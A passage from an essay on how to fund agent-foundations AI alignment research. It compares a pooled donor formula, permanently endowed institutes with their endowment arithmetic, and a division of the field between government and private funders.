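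Lightcone Commons uses the second. Under its formula, funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets, and each stops contributing once the project's total funding reaches that funder's limit. Suppose a donor with $9 million to give wants a theorist to receive at most $100,000, and a donor with $1 million sets the limit at $150,000. They split the first $100,000 nine to one, and the smaller donor pays the last $50,000 alone. The theorist gets $150,000, of which the smaller donor pays $60,000.

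A public agency could in principle join a pool like this and pay only for projects it approved, leaving the strangest ones to private donors. But it would have to convince its auditors that a platform run by an interested party had treated applicants fairly. When EA Funds announced it would distribute some of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a reader pointed out that many recipients were likely to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

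### Endowed institutes

Another option is to give researchers permanent jobs. In 1930 Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with a $5 million gift. Its first director, Abraham Flexner, believed scholars did their best work when nobody asked them for useful results. The institute hired Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, and later gave a permanent place to Kurt Gödel, whose theorems underlie much of MIRI's early work.

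An endowment big enough to last forever has to earn each year's costs. If it can safely pay out 4% a year, a $4 million budget requires

$4 million / 0.04 = $100 million

That is less than Coefficient Giving promised to Resolution. But someone who expects transformative AI soon has little reason to fund agent foundations in perpetuity. With the same 4% return, a fund meant to run out after *T* years needs only

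$4 million × (1 − 1.04^(−*T*)) / 0.04

which is about $32 million for ten years and $54 million for twenty. Researchers would get a decade without grant applications, and the donor could not end their jobs by changing their mind.

The risk is choosing the wrong people. If a founder hires 20 theorists who share one approach, the approach may survive for a decade after everyone else has given up on it. Permanent staff may also reject kinds of work they think don't belong at their institute. Von Neumann built one of the first modern computers at the Institute for Advanced Study, largely with money from the military and other government agencies. After he died in 1957, the institute ended the project, partly because many of his colleagues thought engineering did not belong there. An institute for agent foundations might be equally reluctant to keep researchers who wanted to test their ideas on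 real AI systems.

An institute can reduce this risk by filling half its places with short-term visitors and having outsiders review its work every few years. The Perimeter Institute is a useful financial model because the Canadian and Ontario governments added money to its founder's gift. It covered a wide range of respectable physics, so public officials could support it without having to defend each theorist. Agent foundations would probably need to be housed with other respectable fields, such as learning theory and formal verification, before a government would contribute.

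### Dividing the field

Governments could instead fund the parts of agent foundations that border on established disciplines and leave the rest to donors. Murphy's 2022 compromise was similar. A formal verification panel could have funded follow-up work to the HOL paper. Kosoy has come closest to this arrangement in practice, with money from both ARIA and private donors.

Most people could put this arrangement into effect without a new institution or a change in the law. Each funder would do what it already does fairly well. On the assumptions in the table, the arrangement would free $16 million of private money over ten years for researchers who have no other source of funding.

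But researchers can move between privately and publicly funded work. If work near learning theory comes with a three-year university contract and work on embedded agency comes with a one-year grant that a donor may not renew, young researchers will sensibly choose learning theory. Privately funded work would then lose people even if its budget stayed the same. Donors could counter this by offering equally long contracts and by paying publicly funded researchers to spend a day or two a week on questions their grants do not cover.
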